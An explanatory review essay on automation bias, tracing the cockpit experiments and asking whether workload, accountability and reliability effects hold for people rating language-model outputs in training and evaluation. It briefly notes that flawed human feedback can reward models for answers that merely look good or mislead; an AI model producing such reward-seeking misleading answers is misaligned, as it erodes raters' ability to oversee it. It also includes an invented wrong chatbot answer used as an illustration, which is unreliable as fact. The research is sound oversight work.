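# Do the Known Moderators of Automation Bias Hold When People Rate Language-Model Outputs?

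## Automation bias and the work of rating model outputs

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of seeking and weighing the evidence oneself. For example, a pilot might shut down an engine because a warning light indicates a fault, even though the engine's gauges are normal, or overlook a failing engine because no light came on. Psychologists described the tendency in the 1990s, mostly in simulated cockpits, and others later studied it in clinics. Researchers also looked for its moderators, the conditions that strengthen or weaken it. The best known are workload, accountability and the machine's reliability (the share of cases in which its output is correct).

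Many people now do a job that looks related. They read text written by a language model and judge whether it is accurate, good, or better than another text. The known moderators of automation bias may not apply to them, because a paragraph of prose differs from a warning light in several ways that could matter.

### The idea and its origin

Airlines and regulators brought automated aids into the cockpit largely to reduce human error. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka suspected that the aids also made new kinds of error possible. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on several years of this work, divides these errors into two kinds. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not point it out. A commission error is following a machine's wrong advice despite available evidence against it.

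In the first experiment in that report, students at a computer kept a symbol on a moving target while they watched a map and a set of gauges. Half of them also had an aid that announced events and recommended a response. An aid here means any system that gives the person judging an alert, label, critique, recommendation or piece of evidence. The experimenters told these students that the aid could be wrong and that the other instruments were always right, so the students had independent evidence, which is information about the right answer that does not come from the system being judged. A student who followed wrong advice had therefore either not looked at the instruments or looked and given the aid more weight. Without the instruments, following wrong advice would show only that the student had received bad information.

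Complacency, a related idea, means checking an automated system less often than its failure rate warrants, whereas automation bias means letting the system's output replace one's own judgment when making a decision. By this definition, someone who inspects a smoke alarm once a year is not complacent if the alarm fails once in a century. The two overlap in practice, since a pilot who has stopped looking at the gauges will also miss whatever the aid misses. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) treats them as different manifestations of overlapping phenomena, with attention central to both. The review also concludes that automation bias affects experts as well as novices, and teams as well as individuals, and that neither training nor instructions can prevent it.

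Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, concluded that automation bias persists with new AI tools and that its size seems to vary with the task, the interface and accountability. Their examples are medical diagnosis, writing with a chatbot's help and correcting machine-proposed labels. These make it reasonable to expect the bias in people who grade a model's prose, though none of them is quite the same task.

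### Why people rate model outputs

The largest use of ratings is in training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare a model's answers, and developers train a second model to predict the raters' preferences. They then train the first model to produce answers that the second scores highly. A typical record is small. Each example in the data behind *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) consists of a prompt, two candidate responses, a label for the preferred one, and a sentence or two in which a person explains the choice. A rater's mistake affects the model's training as well as the record. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) point out in *Human-AI Complementarity* that unreliable feedback can reward answers that only look good, including misleading ones.

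Researchers also use ratings to measure models. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, asked practising lawyers to judge model-written work on 30 legal tasks. The lawyers gave 1,539 scores against a rubric (a list of criteria with points attached) and 1,530 preferences between pairs. There is no answer key for a good client memo, so the researchers prompted a model to write each piece at three levels of quality and checked whether the judgments recovered the intended order. The way of asking evidently matters a good deal, even among experts, since preferences recovered the order far better than rubric scores did (an average rank correlation of 0.908 against 0.150) and took less than half the time.

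Fact verification is narrower and has clearer right answers. Jain and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, took 1,918 sentences from answers the company's Gemini models had given to users, and asked crowd workers, who could search the web, whether each sentence was accurate. The workers were right 75.1% of the time on average, compared with 87.7% for an AI system the researchers had built for the same task.

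Figures like these explain why developers hand much of the judging to models. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) lists methods in which a language model produces preference data from a few written principles, or scores answers against a rubric. But Jain and colleagues note that developers still use human input to train AI raters and human judgments to evaluate them, so a systematic human error can reach the trained model through the AI raters.

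### Three arrangements of the work

The word "rating" covers at least three arrangements, and they differ in exactly the respects that mattered in the cockpit.

In unassisted rating, a person judges a model's output with no machine commentary on it. Suppose the output is a paragraph about a bridge that gives its opening year as 1894. A rater who does not already know the year has only the output to go on, so the output is both the advice and the thing being judged. A pilot who gets an engine warning, by contrast, can check it against the engine's gauges. The rater has to check the date from memory or with a search, and must first suspect that this particular date needs checking.

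In assisted rating, an aid gives the rater a critique, label or evidence about the output. This arrangement most resembles a pilot with a warning system. The output corresponds to the engine, the aid's comment to the warning, and the sources the rater can consult to the gauges. Aids vary widely in how much of the work they do. The one that Jain and colleagues built splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, selects quotations, reasons about each claim and gives a verdict with a confidence percentage. The researchers could show raters any part of this and hide the rest. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the danger of giving raters a lot of help. A rater who receives the answer together with a persuasive explanation might always defer, which could remove the point of having a person there. Unlike a warning light, which seldom shares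 the engine's faults, an aid built on a language model may also make the same mistakes as the text it comments on.

Suggestion review means accepting or correcting a label or value that a machine has proposed. Firms that prepare training data use it heavily and call it pre-annotation. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people review proposed figures for carbon dioxide emissions that came from tables in company reports. The researchers controlled the suggestions, so they knew which ones were wrong. As in unassisted rating, the machine's advice is also the thing being judged. But here the reviewer has only one number to check, and the company's table is independent evidence that settles whether it is right. A paragraph of model output may contain a dozen claims, with nothing to mark where each one begins.

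The results from suggestion review therefore apply only partly to raters of prose, because checking a suggestion is far easier to define, and probably easier to do, than checking prose.

### Over-reliance and under-reliance

To find out whether an aid has misled anyone, a researcher needs to know how the same kind of rater would have done without it. Over-reliance is doing worse with an aid than without it on the items where the aid is wrong. As a number:

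over-reliance = error rate on aid-wrong items with the aid − error rate on aid-wrong items without it

Under-reliance still means judging wrongly on items where the aid is right. Jain and colleagues measure it as the error rate on those items, without subtracting anything.

Their own results show how the two measures work. They used the 280 sentences on which their system was least confident. Its verdict was right on only 60.5% of them. Some raters saw only the system's search results and selected quotations. Where the verdict was wrong, these raters erred on 36.0% of sentences and unaided raters on 38.5%, so over-reliance was −2.5 percentage points, not significantly different from zero. Where the verdict was right, the aided raters erred on 20.7% and the unaided on 28.7%. Other raters also saw the system's reasoning and verdict. They erred on only 14% of sentences where the verdict was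 right, the lowest under-reliance in the experiment, but did significantly worse than unaided raters where it was wrong. The gain and the loss roughly cancelled, so overall accuracy did not significantly improve, and looking only at overall accuracy might have hidden both effects.

The under-reliance figure of 20.7% may overstate how often raters rejected good help, because some sentences are hard and the quotations may not have resolved them. The label "aid-wrong" is also rough. Jain and colleagues sorted sentences by the system's final verdict, and they acknowledge that the evidence behind a wrong verdict may still have been sound and useful. Raters who were shown only quotations did not see the verdict.

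Over-reliance is also not the same thing as automation bias. A rater may study a misleading argument carefully and still believe it. The measure counts that error as over-reliance because the aid made the rater do worse, but the rater did not skip the weighing. A rater can also skip the weighing and do better on average. On the full set of sentences, an average crowd worker who copied the system's verdict every time would have raised their accuracy from 75.1% to 87.7%. That worker would still have been wrong on every item the system got wrong, and those are the items for which an overseer wants a human rater.

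### Sensitivity and criterion

One rater may let through more errors than another because they are worse at telling wrong outputs from right ones, or because they are just as good at it but need to be more suspicious before they object. Signal detection theory separates these two explanations. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who must detect inaccurate or unfair outputs.

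Signal detection theory assumes that every output arouses some degree of suspicion in the rater. Wrong outputs arouse more on average, but the distributions for right and wrong outputs overlap, so some right outputs seem more suspicious than some wrong ones. The rater flags an output when suspicion passes a threshold. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the averages of the two distributions, in standard deviations. The criterion, written c, is the position of the threshold. Both are calculated from the hit rate H, the share of wrong outputs that the rater flags, and the false-alarm rate F, the share of right outputs that the rater flags.

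d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.025) is about −1.96. A rater with a higher d′ discriminates better, and one with a higher c is more reluctant to flag.

Suppose two raters each judge the same 100 outputs, of which 20 are wrong.

| | Rater A | Rater B |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted (of 80) | 70 | 78 |
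| Wrong outputs accepted (of 20) | 10 | 16 |
| Correct judgments (of 100) | 80 | 82 |
| Hit rate | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.125 | 0.025 |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 1.15 | 1.12 |
| Criterion, c | 0.58 | 1.40 |

A and B have nearly equal sensitivity, but B is slightly more accurate and lets six more errors through. If A were a rater without an aid and B the same rater with one, a study reporting accuracy would show a small improvement, while one reporting errors caught would show a drop from ten to four. The rater would have become more accepting, with almost no change in the ability to tell right from wrong.

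B is more accurate than A only because most of the outputs are right. A rater who accepted all 100 without reading them would score 80, the same as A. If half of the outputs were wrong and both raters accepted right and wrong outputs at the same rates as before, A would be right about 69% of the time and B about 59%. Which rater is preferable depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If the ratings are used for training, accepting an error may teach the model to repeat it.

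An experiment on machine judges found a large shift of this kind. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models accept or reject restaurant recommendations, some with a planted error, and varied the detail of the account of claimed checks that came with each one. The models caught at least 99% of the errors throughout, but as the account grew more detailed, the most susceptible model went from rejecting 58% of the correct recommendations to rejecting 96%. Chen and colleagues interpret this as a change of criterion, which is probably right, but with hits already near 100%, a rise in false alarms also lowers the calculated d′. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) describes the reverse problem in studies of vigilance, where people watch for rare events. If false alarms start near zero, growing reluctance to respond looks just like falling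 sensitivity. To distinguish a change in criterion from a change in sensitivity, an experiment needs raters who make both some misses and some false alarms.

Beck and colleagues count both mistakes, but they call a miss "undercorrection" (overlooking an error in a suggestion) and a false alarm "overcorrection" (changing a suggestion that was right).

### What would count as a replication

A study of people rating model outputs replicates a known moderator if its manipulation is comparable to the original, the effect goes in the same direction, and the study includes either an unaided baseline or items on which the researchers know the machine is wrong.

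Comparability is the easiest condition to overlook. For instance, telling people that they will have to justify their decisions and paying them a bonus for correct ones both raise the stakes, but they are different manipulations, so a result for one is weak evidence about the other. The effect should match the original in direction but need not match it in size, because the tasks differ too much. It helps to have both hits and false alarms, because raters who accept fewer errors may simply have begun to flag everything.

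The last condition offers a choice because the original experiments could not measure both kinds of error the same way. Skitka could compare omissions with and without the aid, since the same events occurred in both groups. Commission errors had no such baseline, because a person without an aid cannot follow its bad advice, so Skitka relied on events in which the aid was wrong and the instruments showed it. Where a baseline is possible, it should come from the same period as the aided ratings. Jain and colleagues reran their baseline for each wave of experiments, reasoning that performance varies with the time of day or week and with practice.

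Errors are harder to identify with certainty in prose than in a gauge reading. Researchers can plant them, as Beck and colleagues could with their figures, obtain careful reference labels, as Jain and colleagues did, or construct levels of quality, as *JudgmentBench* does. Agreement among raters is a poor substitute. Beck and colleagues warn that it can overstate quality when several people saw the same machine suggestion, since they may all have accepted the same mistake.

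A null result counts as a failure to replicate a moderator only if the study was large enough to detect the effect; otherwise, the moderator remains untested. Beck and colleagues calculated that they needed at least 2,750 participants for a design with eight conditions. Jain and colleagues compared forms of assistance across ten groups that averaged 72 raters each. Groups of that size were enough to reveal large effects of a misleading verdict but could easily have missed a modest one.

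## Omission and commission errors in the original experiments

A pilot who overlooks falling oil pressure has made an omission error only if the missing warning explains the oversight, and some pilots would have overlooked it anyway. A commission error can be either following wrong advice without checking it or following it after seeing that the other instruments disagree. Skitka's first experiment dealt mainly with whether missing warnings caused people to miss problems, and three later studies in the same NASA report dealt with the difference between the two kinds of commission error.

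### The simulated flight task

Eighty undergraduates each worked alone at a screen with four quadrants. They continuously tracked a moving target with a joystick, the task that needed the most attention. They also pressed one of two buttons whenever their aircraft passed a red or blue triangle on the map. When a gauge entered its red zone, they pressed a button for it, or a reset button if three gauges did so together. A gauge returned to normal after ten seconds, so a student who did not look in time lost the chance to respond. The eight trials, each a little over eight minutes long, included 100 events in total, 22 on the map and 78 on the gauges.

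Half of the students had the aid, which displayed its messages in the fourth quadrant. It announced 88 of the events correctly and failed to announce six. For another six, it gave a wrong directive that the gauges or the map contradicted.

| Events | Number | Average correct, with the aid | Average correct, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid right | 88 | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Aid silent | 6 | 3.56 | 5.82 |
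| Aid's directive wrong | 6 | 2.08 | 6 (implied by the total) |
| All | 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

On average, the aided students missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while the unaided students missed 0.18 (3%). The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives (65%). Of the 39 whose results the report breaks down, one followed none of the wrong directives and nine followed all six. In a second experiment in the series, on crews and training, students again followed more than half of the wrong directives.

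The discussion in the NASA report gives the aided students' accuracy on the unannounced events as 65%, but the means imply 59%, since the students missed an average of 2.44 of the six events. Skitka probably gave the commission error rate by mistake. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), a news account of the published paper, gives 41%, 3% and 65%, which agree with the means.

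The aid nevertheless improved performance overall. It raised the number of correct responses by about 11 on the events it announced correctly, which outweighed the losses on the other 12. The abstract of *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports that people without the aid outperformed people with it, which is true of the six unannounced events but not of the whole session. However, the aided students' average was hardly better than the 88 that a student would have scored by obeying every message and ignoring everything else.

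Students underestimated the aid, so an inflated opinion of it does not seem to explain their errors. The aid announced 94% of events, but the students guessed about 81%, and they underestimated the accuracy of its directives by a similar amount. Students who felt more strongly that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more omission errors (r = 0.44) and more commission errors (r = 0.66). Those who thought that the aid had given more wrong directives followed fewer of them (r = −0.44; Skitka's text reverses this relation, but the table is clear). These correlations come from a questionnaire that students filled in afterwards, so a student who had relied on the aid may simply have described that behaviour as handing over responsibility.

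### Why only omission errors had a baseline

Neither group got a message on the six unannounced events, so the groups differed only in whether the session had accustomed them to receiving announcements or to watching for events themselves. The difference in misses, 2.26 events out of six, therefore estimates how having the aid affected the students' watchfulness.

The two groups can't be compared this way on events with wrong directives, because the unaided students received no directives. The totals suggest that they automatically got full marks on these events. Subtracting their other results from their total of 83.68 leaves six out of six, which is surprisingly good for students who failed on 18% of the ordinary events. If they did receive those points automatically, the aided group's overall lead of five events is smaller than it should be.

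The 3% miss rate also looks low compared with that 18%. One reason is that Skitka counted any response to an unannounced event as noticing it, even pressing the wrong button, but required the correct response to an ordinary event. The same rule applied to both groups, so the comparison between them is still fair, but the 3% doesn't measure the unaided students' general error rate.

Commission errors can have a baseline if people sometimes take the wrong action without any advice. In a simulator study by Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992), an electronic checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire, and 75% did so, compared with 25% of those with a traditional checklist. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell and colleagues (2017) counted both kinds of error as medical students did simulated prescribing tasks with and without computer alerts. Without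 alerts, the students made omission errors in 49.1% of scenarios and commission errors in 7.4%. When the software failed to raise a needed alert, omission errors rose to 77.8%, and when it raised a false one, commission errors rose to 64.3%.

Omission errors were more common than commission errors in the prescribing study, but well over half of the omission rate was present without the software. Relative to these baselines, the wrong advice had the larger effect, adding about 57 percentage points to commission errors, while the missing alerts added about 29 to omission errors. In the flight task, unaided students missed almost nothing, so the raw omission rate was close to the aid's effect.

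### Failing to look, or looking and discounting

When people follow wrong advice, we can't tell from that alone whether they saw the evidence against it. *Aviation Today* describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which a warning system gave a false warning of an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators of fire were available. Nearly all of the pilots shut down the engine, yet they wrote on a questionnaire afterwards that the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. They may never have looked at the other indicators, or they may have looked and given the warning more weight than they later admitted.

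Skitka tried to separate the two explanations with three scenario studies in which students did not have to check the gauges themselves. They read what the computer and the gauges indicated, and how often each was right. Students should still favour the computer if people discount evidence that does not come from a computer, but not if people merely fail to look at other evidence.

In the airplane scenario, 70 students imagined hearing a bang and smelling smoke in a twin-engined airliner. The computer reported a fire in engine 1 and recommended shutting it down, while the gauges showed engine 1 running normally and engine 2 failing. Each student chose which engine to shut down 18 times, once for each combination of three reliabilities for the computer, three for the gauges, and a near or distant airport. The reliabilities were 50%, 80% and 90% (99% in some parts of the report). Skitka scored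 each choice +1 if it followed the computer and −1 if it followed the gauges, so students who had no preference between the sources would average zero. The mean was 0.01. Most students followed whichever source was more reliable, and the distance to the airport made no difference.

Individual scores, though, had two peaks, at −0.33 and +0.33, and Skitka concluded that some people prefer computers and others prefer gauges. The position of the peaks suggests that these preferences may have been quite weak, with many students using them only to break ties. The two sources were equally reliable in six of the 18 choices. A student who always followed the more reliable source would therefore score +0.33 (6/18) by siding with the computer in every tie, or −0.33 by siding with the gauges.

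The other two scenarios also had averages near zero, −0.01 among 69 students and 0.04 among 61. Unlike in the airplane scenario, one source called for action and the other did not. In the car scenario, the computer and the gauges disagreed about whether the engine was overheating. Students leaned towards whichever source implied that they should stop, but only if they were in a safe neighbourhood. In the nuclear scenario, they leaned towards whichever source called for shutting down the reactor (a mean of 0.36 when it was the computer and −0.38 when it was the gauges). They leaned more strongly when leaving an overheating reactor running could release radioactivity.

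This preference for acting makes the flight task's results harder to interpret. The wrong directives told students to press a button when the instruments usually called for no press or a different one. Some commission errors may therefore reflect readiness to act more than reliance on the aid. A wrong all-clear would avoid this problem, because a driver who continues home on the computer's assurance follows bad advice without taking any new action. The preference for acting also cannot explain omission errors, since the students who made them did not act.

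Skitka concluded that people make commission errors mostly because they fail to look at the evidence, and welcomed this, reasoning that designers can make evidence more noticeable but would struggle to change how people weigh it. The scenarios show that students had no general prejudice in favour of computers, but are weaker evidence about what happened in the flight task. A person reading two percentages can treat the choice as arithmetic, and has no joystick to hold and no history of the aid being right. Nobody had recorded where students looked during the flight task, so it remained possible that busy people see the gauges but discount them.

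### A record of what people looked at

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, recorded which readings participants checked when diagnosing faults. The participants, all engineering students, supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When something broke, they had to identify the fault and order the right repair. Each reading stayed hidden until a participant clicked on it, and then appeared for ten seconds. The researchers had worked out which readings were necessary to confirm each diagnosis, so they could tell from the clicks whether a participant had opened enough of them to catch a mistake.

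In the first experiment, 42 participants had an aid that diagnosed faults and 14 did not. During the main task, the aid diagnosed 18 faults in a row correctly and then misdiagnosed one. Eighteen of the 42 aided participants (43%) made a commission error by accepting the wrong diagnosis. One of the 14 unaided participants (7%) misdiagnosed the same fault, which provides a baseline for comparison.

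Failing to look does not fully explain why those 18 people followed the aid. Seven had skipped some of the evidence, but the other 11 had opened every reading they needed.

The click record alone suggests that these 11 participants saw the evidence and discounted it. Manzey and colleagues doubted this because of how long participants spent on each reading. Those who caught the mistake had slowed down sharply when the readings contradicted the aid, but those who followed the aid had spent no longer on each reading than when it was right, as if they had noticed nothing unusual. The researchers compared this to inattentional blindness, in which people look straight at something and fail to see it.

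They tested the idea with 88 new participants, stopping the simulation as soon as each person had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis and asking what the readings had shown. Of the 11 who had accepted it, six had not opened all the necessary readings, and four had opened them all but could not report them correctly. The other person reported the contradictory readings accurately but could give no clear reason for following the aid anyway. Of the 77 who had rejected the diagnosis, only four could not remember everything they had checked.

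Eleven errors are too few to estimate how common each cause is, and the memory test does not clearly separate the causes. Three of the four who misreported the evidence said that the nitrogen flow had been at its standard level, as the aid's diagnosis implied, when it had been much lower. They may have barely registered the reading, as Manzey and colleagues believe, or they may have read it correctly and later remembered what the diagnosis led them to expect. The diagnosis may also have affected how they read the number in the first place. The researchers think such a confirmation bias unlikely, because the participants were thoroughly trained and the readings were unambiguous. But inattention alone does not quite explain why the wrong memories agreed with the aid.

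Still, the experiments make both simple explanations less plausible. Skitka was probably right that people seldom recognize contrary evidence and then override it. But getting them to look isn't enough, because a person can complete every step of a check without taking in the result.

### Weak and strong automation bias

In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) name the two ways people make these errors. Weak automation bias is following a machine's output, or its silence, without consulting readily accessible evidence that contradicts it. Strong automation bias is following it while aware of such evidence. The distinction matters to them mainly for moral reasons. They regard the weak form as negligence and the strong form as deference, in which people give the machine's judgment more authority than their own.

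Jovchevski and colleagues count information as accessible if someone with the right expertise for the role could, with their best effort, recognise it as contradictory. They exclude evidence that exists in the system but would take the person an unreasonable amount of work to reach. An operator with far too many cases to check is therefore not biased by their definition, however many errors the operator misses.

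Jovchevski and colleagues find an example of the strong form in an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues (2025), in which 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in samples. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, the experts replaced their own assessment with a contradictory one from an AI system. The change improved the estimate 29 times and made it worse 38 times. Jovchevski and colleagues count the 38 worsened estimates as automation bias.

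Jovchevski and colleagues argue that whether someone trusts a system too much depends on how good the system is, regardless of the person's confidence. They are answering the possible objection that it isn't irrational for an unsure expert to defer to a system that is usually good. They imagine a loan officer who tentatively thinks that an applicant with an irregular income is creditworthy. The officer knows that the scoring system's data contain too few people with such incomes, but accepts its high-risk label because the system has generally been accurate. If the decision turns out to be wrong, they argue, it was biased even though the officer felt unsure.

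The example is convincing because the officer had a specific reason to distrust the system on this applicant. The pathology figures are less convincing because experts cannot know in advance which of their changes will be mistakes, and even a sensible policy of deferring will produce some. We would have to consider all 67 changes together to judge whether the experts deferred too readily, and a split of 38 to 29 could easily arise by chance.

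Jovchevski and colleagues' better evidence comes from a trust game run by Klingbeil and colleagues (2024). Players saw a partner's record, judged how likely the partner was to cooperate, and then received advice. Among players who had judged the partner very unlikely to cooperate, 6% of the control group cooperated anyway, compared with 44% of those who received advice encouraging cooperation that was labelled as coming from an AI. The same advice labelled as an expert's had no significant effect. These players had already drawn a conclusion from the contrary evidence, so a failure to look at it cannot explain the difference. Skitka's students showed no comparable preference for the computer, perhaps because they were told how reliable each source was.

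Participants who opened every reading in the life-support task and then misreported what it showed are hard to classify as having weak or strong automation bias. Their bias was not weak by the definition above, because they consulted the evidence. It was not strong either, because someone who believes that the nitrogen flow was normal is not aware of any contradiction. Jovchevski and colleagues sometimes describe the strong form more loosely, as bias that persists after a person has "attended to" the evidence, with attention ranging from simple registration to careful weighing. But these participants seem not to have even registered the evidence.

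Widening the weak form to cover any evidence that the person did not take in would still reserve the strong form for evidence they knew about and overrode, where the charge of deference makes sense. But it would group people who tried to check with people who did not, and negligence is a less fitting charge against those who tried. It would also hide a difference that matters when designing a remedy. A rule that people must open the evidence before accepting a diagnosis could have prevented at most seven of the 18 errors in Manzey and colleagues' first experiment and at most six of the 11 in their second, because everyone else who erred had already opened it.

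## Omission and commission errors when the thing judged is text

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to clean a toilet bowl and gets this invented answer: "Limescale is mostly table salt. White vinegar dissolves it because vinegar is an alkali. Leave the vinegar in the bowl for an hour. Bleach will remove any stains that remain."

An aid checks the answer and flags the sentence that calls vinegar an alkali, since vinegar is an acid. It does not flag the error in the first sentence about limescale, which is mostly calcium carbonate. Each of the last two sentences is fine on its own, but vinegar and bleach give off chlorine gas when mixed, and the answer doesn't warn about this. A rater can therefore misjudge a flagged error, an unflagged error or a missing warning. Whether the mistake is an omission or a commission error depends on what the aid contributed.

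### The two errors in each arrangement

The cockpit terms fit assisted rating best. A rater makes an omission error by passing the false sentence about table salt because the aid flagged only the one about vinegar. As with the pilot, only a comparison with unaided raters can show that the missing flag caused the error. A commission error requires wrong advice. If the aid also flagged the true sentence about stains, a rater would commit this error by marking it as false without looking it up.

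Some aids give a verdict on every sentence, which changes how a missed error is classified. If the aid had labelled the sentence about table salt "accurate", a rater who let it through would have been following wrong advice, making the mistake a commission error instead of an omission error. Error rates are therefore hard to compare between aids that leave sentences unmarked and aids that explicitly approve them.

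In unassisted rating, the answer is the only machine output. A rater who believes its false claim about table salt is following wrong advice, which is a commission error if the rater could have looked it up. Overlooking the missing warning is the closest equivalent to an omission error, in which a person misses a problem because the automation did not flag it. A rater asked beforehand what a good answer should contain might have thought of chlorine gas, yet not think of it after reading an answer that seems complete. To show that the answer caused the oversight, a researcher would need raters who listed what a good answer should contain without seeing this one.

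In suggestion review, the machine proposes the judgment itself, such as a list of marked errors. Keeping a wrong mark is a commission error, and failing to add a mark the machine left out is an omission error.

### Content that the model left out

Translators and clinicians also use "omission" for content that a machine left out, whether or not a reviewer catches it. An omission error, by contrast, is a reviewer's mistake in checking the text. The two occur together only when a reviewer overlooks missing content because the machine did not flag it.

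Missing content is hard to study because raters have no words to flag. Jain and colleagues had people judge one sentence at a time because that made reliable reference labels easier to collect, so a missing warning could not count as an error in their experiments. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024) had raters highlight the faulty words in a translation and gave them a separate tag for missing content.

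Few studies have measured how often people notice such gaps. *For the record*, a review of research on software that drafts clinical notes, concludes from simulation studies that omissions may be especially hard to spot, because the reviewer has to recognise what is absent. It reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, but these figures do not separate omissions from other errors.

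*QE4PE* (Sarti et al., 2025) provides a little direct evidence. Professional translators corrected machine translations from English into Italian or Dutch, some with highlights on words that might be wrong and some without. The researchers planted 13 serious errors, including a deleted negation. Ten of the 24 translators corrected the deleted negation, while 18 corrected an error that reversed the meaning of a verb. Highlights on the passage with the missing negation did not seem to help. Five of the 12 translators whose highlights marked it in both languages made the correction, compared with three of the six who had no highlights. The result is consistent with the clinical reviewers' explanation, but one planted error of each kind is not enough to establish that missing words are harder to notice than wrong ones.

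### Errors that the aid did not flag

Few experiments have measured what raters do about errors that an aid misses, and most of them concern translation. A translation is easier to check than a chatbot's answer because the rater has the original text as independent evidence for every sentence.

Zouhar and colleagues came closest to repeating Skitka's unannounced events. Professional translators rated German translations of English texts by marking errors and then giving a score from 0 to 100. Some started with error marks from a GPT-4-based aid, and others started with unmarked text. The researchers occasionally garbled part of a translation (one example ends with "the meeting squirrels are never") and left the garbled words unmarked.

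The aided raters marked 71% of these errors and the unaided raters 56%, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the aid had made raters less watchful. But the unaided raters had probably noticed more errors than they marked. Everyone saw both the garbled and the original version of each passage, and the unaided raters gave the garbled one a lower score 86% of the time, compared with 76% for the aided raters. The unaided raters also ended up with far fewer marks of any kind (0.45 per passage against 1.63), so the aid may have got people into the habit of marking things. The two measures therefore conflict on whether the aid improved detection. Neither tells us much about subtle errors, since a reader hardly needs to be vigilant to notice errors this obvious.

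The misses made raters less likely to accept the aid's marks. They accepted 84% in the document just before a garbled passage and 73% in the document just after it.

Raters usually marked no errors in passages where the aid had marked none. Zouhar and colleagues take this as a sign that the aid misses few errors, and they suggest leaving such passages out to save up to 24% of the budget. But the result would be the same if raters had stopped looking for errors. We need to know how many errors people find in the same texts without an aid to tell these explanations apart.

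*MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025) provides a rough comparison between professional translators who started from clean text and those who reviewed error marks from automatic systems. Translators who started from clean text marked 2.7 times as many errors as the systems did. For Chinese–English translations, those who started from the systems' marks kept or amended about 71% of them and added 1.74 new marks for every one supplied, giving about 2.45 times the systems' total. The same calculation for English–German gives about 2.77. So a sparse set of marks does not seem to have convinced these raters that little was wrong, although similar totals do not prove that they found the same errors as translators who started from clean text.

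Sarti and colleagues' results differ by language. In social media posts, Dutch translators with highlights changed 7% to 11% of the characters outside the highlights, while those without highlights changed 15% to 17% of the same text, as we would expect if people stop looking where nothing is marked. Italian translators changed more of the unhighlighted text when they had highlights (13% to 18%) than when they didn't (4% to 7%). Sarti and colleagues suggest that culture may play a part, but with only three translators per condition in each language, individual habits could also explain much of the difference. Fewer edits are also not necessarily worse, because translators often change acceptable wording.

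The planted errors are a better guide, but there are only 13 of them. Only two cases allow a clean comparison where a highlighter missed the error in both languages. All six translators without highlights corrected the first error, a superfluous addition, but only three of the six whose highlighter had missed it did. The second was a wrong acronym, which one of six translators corrected without highlights and two of six corrected with them. Over all 13 errors, translators with highlights corrected 60% to 63%, compared with 44% for those without, even though two of the three sets of highlights missed more than a third of the errors. An aid can evidently do some harm where it misses errors and still help overall, as in Skitka's flight task.

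In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), 29 developers reviewed small programs containing planted problems such as duplicated code and faulty logic. Developers who started from a ChatGPT review kept 89% of the issues it raised and looked mainly at the lines it had commented on, while those who worked alone commented on a wider variety of places. The ChatGPT group found a larger number of minor problems but not of serious ones.

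This looks like narrowed attention. It would amount to omission errors only if developers had missed problems they would have found alone, and the number of serious problems they found did not fall significantly. These experiments provide weak evidence that raters of text search less where an aid has marked nothing, but the effect is not as clear as in the flight task. A convincing test would plant subtle errors in open-ended answers, leave some unflagged, and have unaided raters judge the same answers.

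### Wrong flags and wrong verdicts

The evidence on commission errors is stronger. Riley and colleagues planted false marks by labelling as a major error one or two words that none of three earlier raters had marked. Translators kept 12.8% of these marks unchanged for Chinese–English and 24.8% for English–German. The rate at which they would have marked the same words unprompted must be close to zero, because no earlier rater had done so. A few people account for much of the effect. One rater kept 78.8% of the false marks, while the medians were 8.8% for Chinese–English and 13.5% for English–German.

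Those raters did not know where the marks came from, and the false marks were mixed in with another translator's genuine marks, so they may have been deferring to a presumed colleague. The result shows that people sometimes accept a wrong judgment they are given about a text, but it does not show that they accept it because a machine made it.

Jain and colleagues' raters knew that their help came from an AI system. The experiment grew out of an attempt to divide the work between the system and people. The system judged each of the 1,918 sentences 50 times, and its confidence was the share of properly formatted attempts that agreed with the majority. The researchers accepted its verdict when confidence exceeded 62% and used a majority vote of unaided raters for the other 280 sentences. This combination was 89.3% accurate, slightly better than the system alone at 87.7%. They then wanted to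 know whether the system could help people judge the sentences it was worst at judging.

The raters came from Prolific, a website that recruits participants for paid studies, and nobody had selected them for skill at checking facts. A judgment counted as correct if it matched the majority of three trained fact-checkers. Each person took part in one of ten conditions. The first had no aid. In the others, raters saw:

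- web search results alone;
- search results with quotations that the aid had selected;
- one of six combinations that included the aid's reasoning, verdicts or confidence;
- a "debate", with one case for calling the sentence accurate and another for calling it inaccurate.

A tutorial told the aided raters that the system made mistakes, and the box that contained its output carried another warning.

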